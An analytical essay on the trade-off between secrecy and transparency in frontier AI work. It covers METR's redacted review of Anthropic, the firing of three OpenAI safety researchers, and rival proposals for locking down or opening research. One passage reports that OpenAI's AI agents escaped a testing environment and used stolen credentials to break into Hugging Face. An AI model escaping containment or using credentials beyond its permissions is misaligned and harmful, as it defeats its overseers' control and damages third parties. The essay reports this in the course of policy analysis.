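When a technology may be dangerous, governments and the public need evidence about it, but some of that evidence may also help competitors. METR ran into this problem when it assessed how much faster Anthropic's research had become. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

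METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't check which fits best. They have to trust METR's judgement, and even METR was very uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said Anthropic redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but because both favour redaction, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have withheld as much if only safety had been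 at stake.

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

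The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not see how close that estimate was to two. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator with access to private documents can thus correct a misleading impression even when it can't publish most of the evidence.

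Redactions are easier to notice than limits on what reviewers may ask. In METR's earlier study of four companies, the redacted information was mostly unimportant to the conclusions. But Cotra explains that METR had to show in advance how each question related to risk, and could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

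### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Companies also have to decide what their employees may tell evaluators. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's main technical contact. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

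OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say publicly what information the researchers had mishandled.

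The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He and his colleagues say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

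Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to decide between these accounts, and both could be partly true. An evaluator investigating an accident may need to know how a company trains and monitors its AI, and competitors would like to know the same things. An employee who answers the evaluator fully might break a confidentiality rule while doing the job properly. OpenAI also has reason to be cautious, because evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally pass secrets between them and are attractive targets for spies.

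Wang warned that other employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups. That seems likely if they don't know what the three did wrong, since it would then be safest to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce the problem by telling staff in writing what they may share with each evaluator.

### The case for locking down AI companies

In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that American AI companies were practically handing their most important secrets to China. He thought stolen algorithmic insights could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He wanted companies to tighten security immediately because they were already developing the methods that would matter most. He expected model weights to become more important later, but preparing to protect them could take years.

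Aschenbrenner wanted companies to start with the practices of secretive investment firms and move towards the protection that RAND recommends against the strongest states. Researchers would eventually work in secure rooms, and nobody could run code without several people's approval. He thought companies would need government help, partly because intelligence agencies know much more about state spying.

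Aschenbrenner's main reason was that a lead of one or two years would let the United States slow down when necessary to make very powerful AI safe. If the lead were only one or two months, he argued, the country would have to race China and accept enormous risks. A company might refuse to adopt enough security because a 10% slowdown could lose it customers. But he thought the country would be far better off doing research at 90% speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen.

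That comparison is too favourable to secrecy, because the choice is seldom between losing everything and losing nothing. Rivals can rediscover ideas, and even very good security misses some leaks. In the leak model with steady output, a leader that makes all its progress in-house must keep its leak rate, including rediscovery, down to about 8% a month to stay a year ahead, or about 4% to stay two years ahead. If half its progress comes from public ideas, these rates must be half as high.

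Aschenbrenner's best example is the trading firm. He had heard that an employee could explain some firms' profitable strategies to a competitor in an hour, yet the firms keep them secret. Ideas that are quick to explain therefore don't always leak quickly. However, trading firms often bar departing employees from joining a rival for months, while California's ban on non-compete clauses prevents AI companies there from doing so. Firms that failed to keep their strategies secret may also have gone out of business, which would make the survivors look more typical than they are.

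He predicted that, without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. In 2026, Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. But distillation and Chinese companies' own research could also explain the small gap, so it doesn't show that he was right about stolen secrets.

### The case for total research transparency

The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view in Plan A, its 2026 proposal for the United States and China to agree to limit the pace of AI progress and let each other see almost all AI research. The group would also open this research to the public, so anyone could read the companies' code and experimental results, or pay for computing time to run their own experiments. Model weights, much of the training data and some other sensitive information would stay inside guarded data centres.

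The plan is to protect the weights with a narrow connection and accept that most insights will get out. All data leaving a site's research data centres would share about one megabyte a second, and a copy of everything would go into a public database. At that speed, two terabytes of weights, Dean's estimate for a leading model, would take 23 days to get out even if nobody else used the connection, while a ten-kilobyte description of a month's best insights would take a hundredth of a second.

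The AI Futures Project favors openness mainly because it would help governments make better decisions. If only company employees understand the latest research, officials have to rely on people whose employer profits from weak rules. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could check a company's claim that its AI is safe. Openness would also make it much harder for a company or a government to train secret loyalties into an AI system that many people depend on.

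Openness would also change what companies want to invent. Many researchers value being able to read an AI model's reasoning, but each company has some incentive to develop more efficient models that reason in a form people can't read. Under Plan A, rivals would immediately see the method for building such models, so inventing it would bring little advantage. Gross's findings on wartime companies offer some support for this argument, since many small companies left fields where they could no longer profit from their inventions. Gross considers that a drawback, whereas the AI Futures Project wants companies to compete less over new algorithms.

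The group compared its open plan with two more secretive ones. In the filtered plan, researchers would work inside guarded sites but could go home, and outsiders would see edited reports. In the closed plan, researchers and government auditors would have to stay inside and could not send information out. The group roughly estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak under each, and acknowledged that it had no expertise in security.

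The table adds a simple calculation of what these estimates would mean for a covert project that broke the agreement. If better methods cut the official projects' computing needs to a tenth, they have halved those needs about 3.3 times. A covert project that learns 67% of this progress misses 1.1 of those halvings, so it needs 2.1 times as much computing power as an official project to get the same result.

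| Regime | Progress that leaks | Computing needed if methods become twice as good | Ten times as good | A hundred times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67% | 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 4.6 times |
| Filtered | 47% | 1.4 times | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| Closed | 14% | 1.8 times | 7.2 times | 52 times |

Secrecy matters little in the first case but enormously in the last. The AI Futures Project therefore relies mainly on preventing companies from developing powerful new algorithms, so that there is less to leak. If these limits failed while research stayed open, covert projects would gain a great deal. The estimates also don't account for how quickly secrets would leak. A closed site that kept most of its methods secret for only a few months would be much less useful than the 14% figure implies.

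The group accepts that openness has other drawbacks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they could not hide the results. Leading companies and much of the American government would probably oppose the plan.

Cotra supports total transparency in principle because it would let scientists discuss evidence with anyone from the first day, without having to guess which facts will matter. But it would require governments to force powerful companies to give up valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She therefore expects a weaker system in which independent auditors see more than the public does. Her job at METR is to develop such a system, and she hopes to place more evaluators inside companies.

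### Is there a deal, and who can be trusted?

Bostrom distinguished between kinds of openness in a 2017 paper on AI development. If a leader publishes its science and source code, rivals can catch up, and a developer with rivals close behind may skip safety measures that take time. He was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and a project's goals, which would let outsiders contribute to safety work and oversee the project's aims.

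This distinction is useful but hard to apply to the case of Anthropic and METR. Evidence about why research is accelerating helps outsiders judge the danger, but it may also show a competitor how to accelerate. A company can publish a test for dangerous behaviour without revealing how it trains its models, but explaining how fast it is moving, and why, will sometimes reveal something useful to competitors.

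Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project over secrecy comes from different assumptions about an agreement with China. Without an agreement, a leader that publishes everything gives up its lead while its rivals remain free to race. If an agreement works, nobody needs a large lead to have time for safety, and openness makes cheating harder to hide.

Aschenbrenner fears that China or another hostile state would misuse powerful AI, and assumes that an American leader would use extra time well. The AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation and about any small group, including an American one, gaining too much power. It is less optimistic than Aschenbrenner about protecting algorithms, but its 14% estimate implies that a sufficiently closed project could keep most of them secret. Even if both agreed on that figure, they could still disagree about whether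 anyone should run such a project.

Both would protect model weights. A shortage of chips limits what criminals can do with published methods, but this protection weakens as methods improve. If the computing needed to train a given model halves every eight months, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $12.5 million two years later, assuming chip prices stay the same. Even if the weights stay secret, publishing methods could eventually let criminals train dangerous models of their own.

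A company could also give evaluators its evidence immediately and publish it later. In Gross's data, inventions that stayed secret for only a few months did not lose citations. If an AI company's secrets last six months on average, about 86% of them will reach rivals within a year, so publishing the evidence after a year would give away relatively little. The delay would be too long for the public to judge a new model before its release, especially if research is accelerating. But outside experts could check whether the evaluators' judgements had been sound, and expecting that check would give evaluators more reason to be careful.
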